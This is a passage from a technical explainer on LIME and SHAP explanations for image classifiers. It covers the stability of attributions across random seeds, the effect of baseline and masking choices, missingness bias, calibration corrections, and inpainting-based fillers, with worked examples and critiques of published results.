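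Their remedy, stratified sampling, ensures that the sample includes masks of every kind, from nearly empty to nearly complete. For each mask, the program first draws a number q between 0 and 1, then shows each region with probability q. Every possible number of visible regions, from 0 to d, is then equally likely. To avoid biasing the regression towards masks that are rare under LIME's own sampling, the program multiplies the locality weight of a mask with s visible regions by

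(d + 1) × C(d, s) / 2ᵈ,

where C(d, s) again counts the masks that show s regions.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two sampling methods on 150 ImageNet photographs, again with ten runs of 1,000 masks at each of the four region counts. They measured three things:

- the range of the classifier's outputs, as a share of its output for the original picture
- the coefficient of variation of the attributions, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean and is low when all regions score about the same
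- the surrogate's R².

Stratified sampling covered a much wider range of outputs, produced fewer flat explanations and raised R² on average. For the hyena image, it highlighted roughly the same spot at all four region counts. On images where ordinary sampling already gave varied outputs, the two methods produced similar explanations.

These gains are weaker evidence than they appear. The range of outputs widens almost automatically because the new sample includes nearly intact pictures, but the correction factor removes most of their influence. With 50 regions, the factor is 5.7 for a mask that hides half of them and about 0.0000001 for one that hides five. The explanation therefore still describes the classifier's behavior on half-hidden pictures. Rashid and colleagues leave a more local version to future work.

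The correction also leaves fewer masks with much influence. If we ignore the locality weight, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) falls from 1,000 to about 250 with 50 regions and to about 125 with 200 regions. A regression with 200 coefficients and 125 effective samples can fit noise, which raises both R² and the variation among attributions. The highlighted spot on the hyena stays in a consistent location, which is better evidence, but it comes from only one image.

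### How much explanations vary between runs

Researchers measure repeatability by running LIME several times on the same image with different random seeds, which determine the masks it draws. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, where 1 means every run ranks the regions in the same order. Other researchers use the Jaccard index of the top-scoring regions, which ignores their order.

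Lindl and colleagues produced ten explanations for each of 100 images, keeping the regions fixed. For the ten regions with the largest average scores, LIME's rankings had a concordance of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.88 between runs. Two variants that fill the hidden regions by inpainting scored 0.852 and 0.723. The test ranks only ten regions selected after averaging, so it doesn't show how often a single run would have selected the same ten.

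Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, report much worse results. They chose one image from each of 100 random ImageNet classes, explained ResNet18's prediction for each image with ten different seeds, and compared the top 20 regions. With LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25, the average Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks. Two explanations with this index share 11 or 12 of their 20 regions. Two random sets of 20 from an image with 50 regions would score about 0.25. In one example, two runs with 16,384 masks each still had an index below 0.4. The surrogate's R² was close to zero. A second network, a small Swin-Transformer, gave similar results.

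Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to the locality weights. In their formula, a mask that hides m regions has weight exp(−m/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.25, hiding one region gives a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth, and hiding ten of 20 regions gives about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the squared errors contribute almost nothing to the regression's loss, so the ridge penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero. When Tan and colleagues gave all masks equal weight, the explanations became more stable, which supports this diagnosis.

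### Does the diagnosis apply to the LIME package?

Tan and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't apply to LIME's default settings. Their formula uses the squared Euclidean distance between masks, which is the number of hidden regions. According to LIME's documentation and published code, the default is the cosine formula that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, which gives a half-hidden picture a weight of about 0.5 however many regions it has. With 1,000 masks, the ridge penalty shrinks a typical coefficient by only about 1%.

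An appendix to *GLIME* explains the discrepancy. Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean, as the original LIME paper recommends for images, but kept the package's bandwidth of 0.25. That bandwidth suits cosine distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A mask that hides 25 of 50 regions has a Euclidean distance of 5, and the package would need a bandwidth of about 4.2 to give it a weight of 0.5.

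With the Euclidean setting, the package's code gives a weight of e⁻⁸ for one hidden region, instead of e⁻¹⁶, because its formula has an extra factor of 2. This hardly helps. With 50 regions, the most intact random mask in a run of 1,000 hides about 14, so its weight is around 10⁻⁴⁹. The untouched picture has weight 1 and the surrogate matches it almost exactly. The other coefficients are then approximately

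βⱼ ≈ Σᵢ πᵢ (1 − zᵢⱼ)(y₀ − yᵢ),

where πᵢ, zᵢⱼ and yᵢ are the weight, entry and output for mask i, as before, and y₀ is the output for the untouched picture. One or two masks with the fewest hidden regions dominate the sum. The highest scores, all minute, go to the regions that those masks happen to hide, and a new seed produces different ones. The near-zero R² has the same cause: the surrogate is almost constant, whether or not a linear model could have fitted the classifier.

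The tiny-weight problem therefore affects users who combine Euclidean distance with the default bandwidth, or who write their own weighting code. DEEL's explanation library uses Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of 45 and draws only 150 samples by default. According to its documentation, a badly scaled bandwidth can push all the weights close to zero. DIANNA, which wraps the LIME package, sets the bandwidth to 25 (*Source code for lime_image*). With cosine distance, this gives every mask a weight above 0.999, so the weighting has practically no effect. Two reports on LIME's stability may therefore describe quite different regressions.

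### What GLIME changes

GLIME is a general framework in which users choose how to draw the samples. One version, GLIME-Binomial, builds the locality weights into the sampling by drawing nearly intact masks more often and giving all masks equal weight. It has the same limit as weighted LIME if the user rescales the ridge penalty to match. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding regions, so it needs no baseline. Tan and colleagues report that both versions give stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples at a bandwidth of 0.25. The table shows the average Jaccard index of the top 20 regions with 1,024 samples and the chance of hiding a region under GLIME-Binomial's formula.

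| Bandwidth | Chance of hiding a region | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The index of 0.998 in the first row may be high only because the samples barely vary. According to the formula, GLIME-Binomial hides each region about once in nine million draws at this bandwidth, so 1,024 samples of a picture with 50 regions would almost always be identical copies of the original. Such runs would agree perfectly but contain no information about any region. The reported index was only 0.952 with 128 samples, so the software may have hidden regions more often than the formula implies. Still, agreement falls as the bandwidth grows and the samples become more varied, which is consistent with low variation raising the index.

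The last row is more informative about ordinary LIME, because at a bandwidth of 5 GLIME-Binomial draws nearly fair coin-flip masks and weights them equally, which resembles the package's default. An index of 0.661 means that two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions. Default LIME is therefore probably much more repeatable than a reader would conclude from the headline figure of 0.4, although several of the top regions may still change from one run to the next.

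GLIME-Gauss is stable at every bandwidth, but it measures the classifier's response to noise. Even accurate, stable scores from noisy images may not show how the classifier would respond if a region were removed. Tan and colleagues include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, as another special case of their framework.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their understanding, and LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For incorrect predictions, they rated how well it helped them understand the error, and LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. GLIME scored higher on seven of the ten images in the first test and all ten in the second. The sample was small, and a match with human intuition is not evidence that an explanation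 describes the classifier correctly. The paper describes only the Euclidean configuration of LIME, so participants probably rated LIME explanations that the tiny weights had already made worse.

### How many masks are enough?

For equally weighted masks, ordinary regression theory gives a simple estimate of the sampling noise. If the surrogate's typical error on a perturbed image is s, the standard deviation of an attribution between runs is about

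2s / √n,

where n is the number of masks. With s = 0.2 and n = 1,000, this is 0.013, so regions whose attributions differ by only 0.01 will often swap places. Halving the noise requires four times as many masks.

For an additive classifier, s is zero, and every run with enough different masks gives practically the same attributions. When the shape detector's shape covers five regions, the noise with 1,000 masks is about 0.01 and each attribution is 0.06, so the shape stands out. With ten regions, the noise and each attribution are both about 0.002.

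A mathematical guarantee is much harder to obtain. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients come within a distance ε of their limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of masks is at least of the order of

max(M, M²) × ε⁻² × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η),

where M is the largest possible output of the classifier, d is the number of regions and ν is the bandwidth. Doubling the number of regions multiplies this requirement by at least 128. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷.

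For a picture with 50 regions and a classifier that outputs probabilities, the theorem would require about 4 × 10⁴² masks to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, ignoring its numerical constants. Only about 10¹⁵ different masks exist, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a default run of 1,000.

However, the theorem gives a sufficient number of masks, and fewer may be enough. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the control as "quite poor" when d is large or ν is small. The factor e^(4/ν²) is the eighth power of the inverse of the smallest possible locality weight, which belongs to the completely hidden picture. That picture almost never appears in a real run. In their shape-detector experiment, 1,000 masks were enough.

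Tan and colleagues prove similar bounds and conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial. The number of samples they prove sufficient grows with d⁹ × 2⁸ᵈ × e^(8/σ²) for LIME and with d⁵ × e^(4/σ²) for GLIME-Binomial. But these are upper bounds on the number needed, so they don't prove that LIME needs more. For 50 regions at the default bandwidth, GLIME-Binomial's bound exceeds 10³⁶, although Tan and colleagues report stability with a few hundred samples in their experiments.

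### Methods that stabilise LIME

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the data determine the number of samples. Their method applies to the version of LIME that selects features one at a time with the Lasso. At each step, the Lasso picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up if LIME drew new samples. If the lead is too small, it increases the number of samples from n to

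n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α is the threshold for the chosen significance level and Z_p is the value that the current lead corresponds to. For example, if a test at the 5% level gives a p-value of 0.2 with 1,000 samples, S-LIME asks for about 3,800.

To show why S-LIME is needed, Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features in each run. Only three features appeared in every run. S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of samples because no amount of data will separate two equally important features. All the regions of the shape detector are equally important. S-LIME also uses the Lasso, which the default settings for images don't, so it is not a direct replacement for them. Tan and colleagues note that S-LIME's stability requires much more computing time.

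Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) designed *SLICE* for images. They distinguish changes in the sign of a region's attribution between runs from changes in its rank. SLICE removes regions whose sign is unstable, measured by an entropy that is highest when positive and negative signs are equally common. It also replaces LIME's usual perturbation with an adaptive one based on Gaussian blur. Bora and colleagues report better consistency and fidelity than LIME and BayLIME, a Bayesian variant. *Reproducibility Study of ’SLICE’* confirms the higher consistency on the image collections Oxford-IIIT Pets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO.

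Removing regions with unstable signs can reduce noise, but it can also remove a region that matters. Suppose showing a region raises the output by 0.3 when a second region is visible and lowers it by 0.3 when the second region is hidden. Its average effect is zero, so sampling noise determines its estimated sign, and filtering by sign stability is likely to discard it. But if both regions are visible in the original image, hiding the first lowers the output by 0.3.

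Other methods change the samples or the regression. Knab and colleagues describe one of each. MPS-LIME links neighbouring superpixels in a graph and samples connected groups, while a Bayesian regression can include prior beliefs about the coefficients. A strong prior makes runs agree even if it is wrong, because it is the same in every run. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025) propose an alternative to random perturbation in *MindfulLIME* and test it on medical images. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose samples instead of drawing them at random.

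### Repeatable but wrong

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix its two random seeds. One controls the explainer's random numbers, including the masks, and the other controls the segmentation algorithm. If the user doesn't set the second, LIME draws it at random, so the region boundaries can also change between runs. The experiments by Lindl and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues kept the regions fixed, so they excluded this source of variation.

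With the same seeds, software and classifier, LIME draws the same masks and returns the same attributions. This helps others check a reported result, but it also reproduces any error that those masks caused. A balanced set of masks can also cause such errors. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if regions A and B are both visible, and ignores region C. The following four masks show each region twice, and every pair of regions appears in all four combinations of shown and hidden.

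| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | shown | 1 |
| shown | hidden | hidden | 0 |
| hidden | shown | hidden | 0 |
| hidden | hidden | shown | 0 |

The average output is 0.5 when C is shown and 0 when it is hidden, so an unpenalised linear surrogate gives C an attribution of 0.5, the same as A and B. Repeating the fit with these masks always gives the same wrong answer. Fitting the surrogate on all eight possible masks corrects the error, giving attributions of 0.5 for A and B and 0 for C.

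Running LIME with several seeds is more informative than fixing one, because the spread of the attributions shows how much they depend on the choice of masks. Averaging the runs reduces this noise but cannot correct an error that all of them share. Rashid and colleagues averaged ten runs for each hyena map, and with 200 regions the maps still did not pick out any clear part of the animal.

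## What happens to the classifier when part of an image is hidden?

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so a patch cannot be deleted from an image the way a word can be deleted from a sentence. LIME and SHAP instead replace the hidden pixels with other values, called the baseline. The change in output that they measure is therefore due partly to the missing content and partly to the baseline. Averaging over more masks or seeds cannot correct an error that comes from the baseline, because every run uses the same one.

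Most perturbed images are also out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the classifier's training images. Few training photographs contain dozens of flat grey patches. The classifier still returns a number for such an image, but its training did nothing to make that number meaningful.

### Baselines that leave evidence in place

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers implies that a region that already matches its baseline scores zero, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Shapley values behave the same way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the Shapley value of feature i in a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average, so a feature at its average value scores zero.

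The choice of baseline can even change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a linear "crow" classifier gives a region's brightness a weight of −2, so that darkness counts as evidence for a crow. If the region's brightness is 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), its attribution is −2 × (0.1 − 1) = 1.8 with a white baseline, 0.8 with a mid-grey one and −0.2 with a black one. Each value correctly measures the region's effect relative to its own baseline.

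Choosing the fill colour more carefully does not always help. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing it, including black, the region's own mean, the mean of the whole image and the mean of the neighbouring regions. On a photograph that the network labelled "band-aid", LIME did not rank the band-aid first under any of them. In some kinds of image, no constant fill value has a natural meaning. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a paper on satellite and aerial images, notes that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

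An object can also remain recognisable after it is replaced. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs, filled the gap in four ways and ran the Inception-v3 network on the edited images.

| Filling | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
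| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred and greyed-out birds keep their outlines, which may be enough to identify some of them. The classifier may also get some answers right from the habitat, which is still visible in every version. Noise had the lowest accuracy, but it also looks the least like a photograph, so low accuracy does not prove that a filling is neutral.

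Blurring causes another problem for methods that satisfy completeness. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire pictures, a ResNet-50 network still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance. If the blurred picture is the baseline, the attributions sum only to the difference between the outputs for the original and blurred pictures, so they leave out any evidence that remains after blurring.

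### Patterns that the mask introduces

The opposite error occurs when the classifier responds to the mask itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs; a standard 224 × 224 picture contains 196 such patches. They compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture, so they had to black out the removed patches. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a separate list of numbers called a token, so they could drop the tokens of the removed patches and run the network on the rest.

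ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each picture was blacked out at random. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. The network often changed its prediction even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so losing important content cannot explain most of the changes. They also used the WordNet hierarchy of concepts to measure how close each new label was in meaning to the original. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original prediction until much more of the picture was hidden, and when it changed, the new label was usually related.

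Agarwal and Nguyen had already seen the same drift with LIME's own masks, which hide irregular regions instead of squares. They generated 100,000 perturbed images from 200 photographs by greying out random regions. ResNet-50 assigned about 20.5% of them to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the labels were spread evenly, those three classes would get 0.3%.

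The drift can make background look more important than the object. In one example from Agarwal and Nguyen, the network gave a picture a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, but greying out parts of the background while the car remained visible lowered it to 0.003. The background might have been real evidence for the class, so they also filled such gaps with realistic content, and the probability often fell less. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they moved a patch around each picture and found that when the patch lay outside the object, the probability changed by an average of 0.09 for a grey patch and 0.04 for a realistic filling.

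A small example shows how such a bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wolf classifier outputs 0.9 for the original picture. Losing the content of the head lowers the output by 0.3, and losing the snow lowers it by 0.1. Each hidden region also creates an artificial edge, which lowers the output by 0.4 times the difference in brightness between the region and the baseline. The head has a brightness of 0.2 and the snow has a brightness of 0.9.

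| Baseline | Attribution of head | Attribution of snow |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38 | 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 |
| White (1) | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14 |

The snow ranks first with a black baseline, but the head ranks first with a white one. This classifier's response to masks is additive, so a linear surrogate fits it with an R² of 1 and repeated runs agree. The checks in the previous two sections would therefore not reveal that the ranking depends on the baseline.

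### What the bias does to LIME explanations

Jain and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters by explaining each prediction with eight baseline colours. They computed the Jaccard index of the top-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction agreed hardly more than random ones would. Some disagreement is legitimate, because changing the baseline changes the comparison, as with the crow. But when agreement is close to chance, the colour determines most of what the user sees, and users seldom have a reason to prefer one colour.

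Their second experiment was a top-k removal test, which hides the k highest-scoring patches and checks whether the prediction changes. A good explanation should change it sooner than a bad one. They compared four sets of scores for each network:

- LIME scores for the network itself
- LIME scores for a copy with the same design, trained from a different random starting point
- LIME scores for the other type of network
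- random scores.

On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so this common test gives no support to the explanations for ResNet-50. But it does not prove that LIME's scores were no better than random. The test blacks out patches, so missingness bias affects the test as well as the explanation. If a network changes its answer whichever patches are blacked out, the test cannot distinguish good scores from bad. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing removal tests in general.

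Dropping tokens from ViT-S changed its predictions fastest when the tokens were chosen using the network's own explanation, and second fastest when they were chosen using its retrained copy's. Using ResNet-50's explanations or random ones had little effect. This is stronger evidence for dropping tokens than ViT-S's perfect consistency across the eight colours, which is guaranteed because dropped tokens have no colour to vary.

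Token dropping requires the user to change how the network runs, so LIME can't use it on a classifier that only returns outputs. The remaining tokens also carry their positions, so the shape of the gap can still affect the network's output.

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on pictures with half of the patches removed. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions far less readily, and its own explanations now did best in the removal test. The retraining made little difference to ViT-S. Retraining suits someone who is still building a classifier, but an auditor who retrained a finished one would be explaining a different network. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random crops and flips, so classifiers whose training already includes pictures with missing or pasted patches may be less vulnerable.

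### Newer networks and attempts at correction

Hiding part of an image can also skew a vision transformer's predictions if the user paints over pixels instead of dropping tokens. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports that ResNets seem to treat a plain-coloured picture as uninformative, whereas a vision transformer often treats one as evidence for a particular class, so its experiments used a blurred picture as the transformer's baseline. Jain and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 show that a colour that is neutral when it fills the whole picture can still skew predictions when it covers only patches.

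The effect of the covering colour also differs between network designs. According to *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), covering an object with colours taken from the scene or the object seems to help convolutional networks classify it. Most of the transformers did worst with scene colours, as people did, although the effects were fairly small. By default, LIME fills a hidden region with its mean colour, which also comes from the scene or the object, so it may remove less evidence from a convolutional network than from a transformer.

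In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured whether networks stay well calibrated on perturbed images. A well-calibrated network is correct on, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.7. The table gives the largest calibration error they found on ImageNet at any level of masking. An error of 0 means perfect calibration. SigLIP is a newer model that matches pictures to text descriptions.

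| Network | Pixels set to zero | Blur | Zero, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

Replacing the hidden parts with blur did much less harm than replacing them with a constant value for three of the four networks, but the choice made almost no difference for ResNet50. A correction called ReCalX divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. It uses a different T for each level of masking, chosen using 200 labelled images. Calibrating only on intact images was not enough, and it raised the ViT's error from 0.262 to 0.306.

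ReCalX also made explanations less sensitive to tiny changes in the picture. For the ViT with pixels set to zero, the average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME and from 1.40 to 1.28 for KernelSHAP. However, ReCalX divides all the scores by the same number, which cannot change their order, so a network that labels a masked dog "maze" will still do so, only with a different probability.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) use a more flexible correction, MCal, which can change the label. They tested vision transformers on three collections of medical images. In one brain scan, the network correctly predicted "tumor", but blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias as the shift in how often the network predicts each class once patches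 are missing, where 0 means no shift. On one of the three collections, the uncorrected network scored 0.170. Making the transformer ignore the hidden patches, as Jain and colleagues had recommended, lowered this only to 0.150. Filling the patches with the average pixel value gave 0.097, and MCal gave 0.009. Retraining scored between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three collections.

This measure can count correct behaviour as bias. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, and even a perfect classifier would give it more often as more patches were masked. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

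MCal passes the network's raw scores through a linear formula, fitted so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the intact one. It improved LIME and SHAP explanations on a test of whether the top-ranked patches alone preserve the network's confidence. But the fitting treats every change of label as an error, including those that occur because the mask hid the evidence. An explanation needs to detect those changes, so such a correction may remove some real effects along with the bias.

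### The two value functions of SHAP

SHAP's theory treats the baseline as part of the value function v(S). Instead of a single replacement, it averages the output over many possible contents of the hidden regions. Researchers disagree about which contents to include. Write f for the classifier, x_S for the visible content and X_H for the random content of the hidden regions. The two candidates are

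marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) | x_S ].

The marginal version, which some papers call interventional, draws the hidden content from the data regardless of what is visible. The conditional version draws only content that could plausibly appear with the visible part.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example in which the two value functions differ. To adapt it to pictures, suppose half of all pictures show a wolf on snow and the other half a husky on grass. A classifier outputs 1 if there is snow and 0 otherwise, ignoring the animal. For a picture of a wolf on snow, the two functions are as follows.

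| Visible | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| snow only | 1 | 1 |
| wolf only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the third row. The marginal version places the wolf on snow half the time and on grass the other half. The conditional version always places it on snow, because wolves never appear anywhere else. The marginal Shapley values are 0.5 for the snow and 0 for the wolf, while the conditional ones are 0.25 each. A user who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the background gets the right answer from the marginal values and a misleading one from the conditional values.

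Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. The pixels fed into a classifier cause its output, so the effect of a region is what happens when someone sets its pixels and leaves the others alone. The conditional version also includes what the visible region implies about the hidden ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version but approximate it with the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation the correct definition, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" it.

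The marginal version has to evaluate the classifier on combinations that never occur, such as a wolf on grass. The hypothetical classifier handles this picture sensibly only because it is defined to respond to snow alone. A real network has not been trained on such pictures, and Kumar and colleagues object that its output there may be irrelevant to the picture being explained. They add that a model can behave differently on masked inputs than on ordinary ones, which can make the explanation misleading.

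The conditional version avoids impossible pictures, but it needs a model of what the hidden regions could contain for every possible set of visible regions, and 50 regions give about 10¹⁵ sets. Kumar and colleagues also show that its results depend on how many features carry the same information. If the segmentation algorithm splits the snow in the example into two regions, each of the three regions gets a credit of 1/6. The snow's share of the credit rises from a half to two thirds, although neither the picture nor the classifier has changed. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

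Chen and colleagues reply that the two versions serve different purposes, so neither is wrong. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit questions about what a particular model does, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit questions about the world the data describe.

They tested each claim on real data. For the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and set the top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. For the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because conditional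 Shapley values also give credit to dropped genes that are correlated with the ones the model kept.

The loan test favours marginal values almost by definition, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the marginal Shapley value. Both tests also use linear models, which apply the same rule to unfamiliar inputs. The tests therefore leave out the most important difficulty with image networks, which is that they behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. In the gene study, Chen and colleagues also found a faster solution, as marginal values worked about as well with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

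The dispute remains open. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal version dominant and says the most common software uses it, whereas *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Marginal values seem better suited to checking what an image classifier relies on, but they are harder to trust because computing them is likely to involve pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on.

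Filling the hidden regions with a fixed colour roughly approximates the marginal version, because the colour doesn't depend on the visible regions, but it uses one replacement picture instead of an average over many. Inpainting roughly approximates the conditional version with a single sample, because it generates a filling that suits the visible regions. Blurring fits neither definition because the blur is computed from the hidden content itself.

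### Filling the gaps with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G keeps LIME's masks and regression but fills the hidden regions with DeepFill, a neural network trained to complete photographs. They compared it with LIME on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and 2,000 scene pictures from Places365, using 50 regions and 1,000 masks. On ImageNet, they drew a box around the high-scoring area and counted an error if its overlap with the labelled object, measured by the Jaccard index, was less than half. The error rate was 28.05% with LIME and 26.55% with LIME-G. They also deleted pixels from the highest-scoring down and averaged the remaining probability (lower is better). This average fell from 0.136 with LIME to 0.117 with LIME-G on ImageNet, and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places365. A third test, the saliency metric, showed practically no difference.

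These improvements are modest, and the first two tests have known weaknesses. Locating the object is a good sign only if the classifier uses the object. A correct explanation of the wolf classifier that relied on snow would fail this test because it would highlight the snow. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, so it is open to the same objection as Jain and colleagues' removal test.

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainting network, LaMa, and named the result LILI. To measure realism, they compared 50,000 perturbed images with 10,000 real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which is the distance between the statistics of the two sets inside an Inception network. They also used the saliency metric on 100 images, cropping each image to its high-scoring area and enlarging the crop. The score is better when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises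 it. Lower values are better for both metrics. The table also includes the average time per explanation without mask expansion, which is described below.

| Method | Filling | Distance from real images | Saliency, no expansion | Saliency, best expansion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Region's mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | not applicable | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.64 | −1.74 | 8.7 |
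| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.77 | −1.82 | 12.1 |

LaMa's fillings were by far the most realistic. DeepFill's were less realistic than plain mean colour, so a generator does not guarantee familiar-looking pictures. LILI's best saliency score is better than LIME's by 0.19, equivalent to about a 21% higher probability for a crop of the same size. But scores varied much more than that between images, with the middle half spanning a range of more than 1, and LILI's best score comes from the expansion that did best on these same 100 images.

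Agarwal and Nguyen found LIME-G's maps more consistent than LIME's across random sets of 500 masks, but Lindl and colleagues ranked LIME most stable, LILI second and LIME-G last. Their comparisons differ in several ways. Agarwal and Nguyen filled LIME's hidden regions with grey, which often pushed every output close to zero, so the regression fitted noise. Lindl and colleagues used mean colour and more masks. They suggest that inpainting is less stable because the filling for a region depends on which other regions are hidden.

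*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes inpainted images as remaining within the training distribution. But even when the images are realistic, what the generator tends to draw influences the explanation. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill works well when it replaces a bird with background, but when they hid the background and left the bird, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. LIME's random masks require both kinds of filling.

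LaMa can also restore the object that the mask was meant to remove. In a photograph of three rose hips, thin strips of fruit remained visible around the hidden region, and LaMa used them to rebuild all three. Lindl and colleagues therefore expand each hidden region by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. The expansion also covers parts of neighbouring regions, so the resulting score no longer reflects one region alone. On average, expanding by three pixels gave the best saliency score, while expanding by eight gave a worse score than no expansion.

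Filling hidden regions with an inpainter instead of black can reverse the meaning of an attribution without changing its size. Suppose a bird covers two regions and the classifier recognises it only if both halves are present. With a black baseline, hiding either half prevents recognition. If the inpainter can complete a half-visible bird, either half is enough, and recognition fails only when both are hidden.

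| A | B | Output, black baseline | Output, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0 |
| shown | hidden | 0 | 1 |
| hidden | shown | 0 | 1 |
| shown | shown | 1 | 1 |

LIME with equally weighted masks gives each region 0.5 in both columns, as do Shapley values. But blacking out A in the original picture lowers the output from 1 to 0, while inpainting it has no effect.

The same tendency can hide a classifier's reliance on background. If a mask covers some of the snow around a wolf, a good inpainter will probably paint more snow to match the rest. A classifier that relies on snow will then barely change its output, so the snow will get a low score. LIME's original demonstration with wolves and huskies used plain grey patches and exposed this kind of fault, but a more realistic filling might have hidden it.

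## Can altered copies of one image show how a classifier treats varied images?

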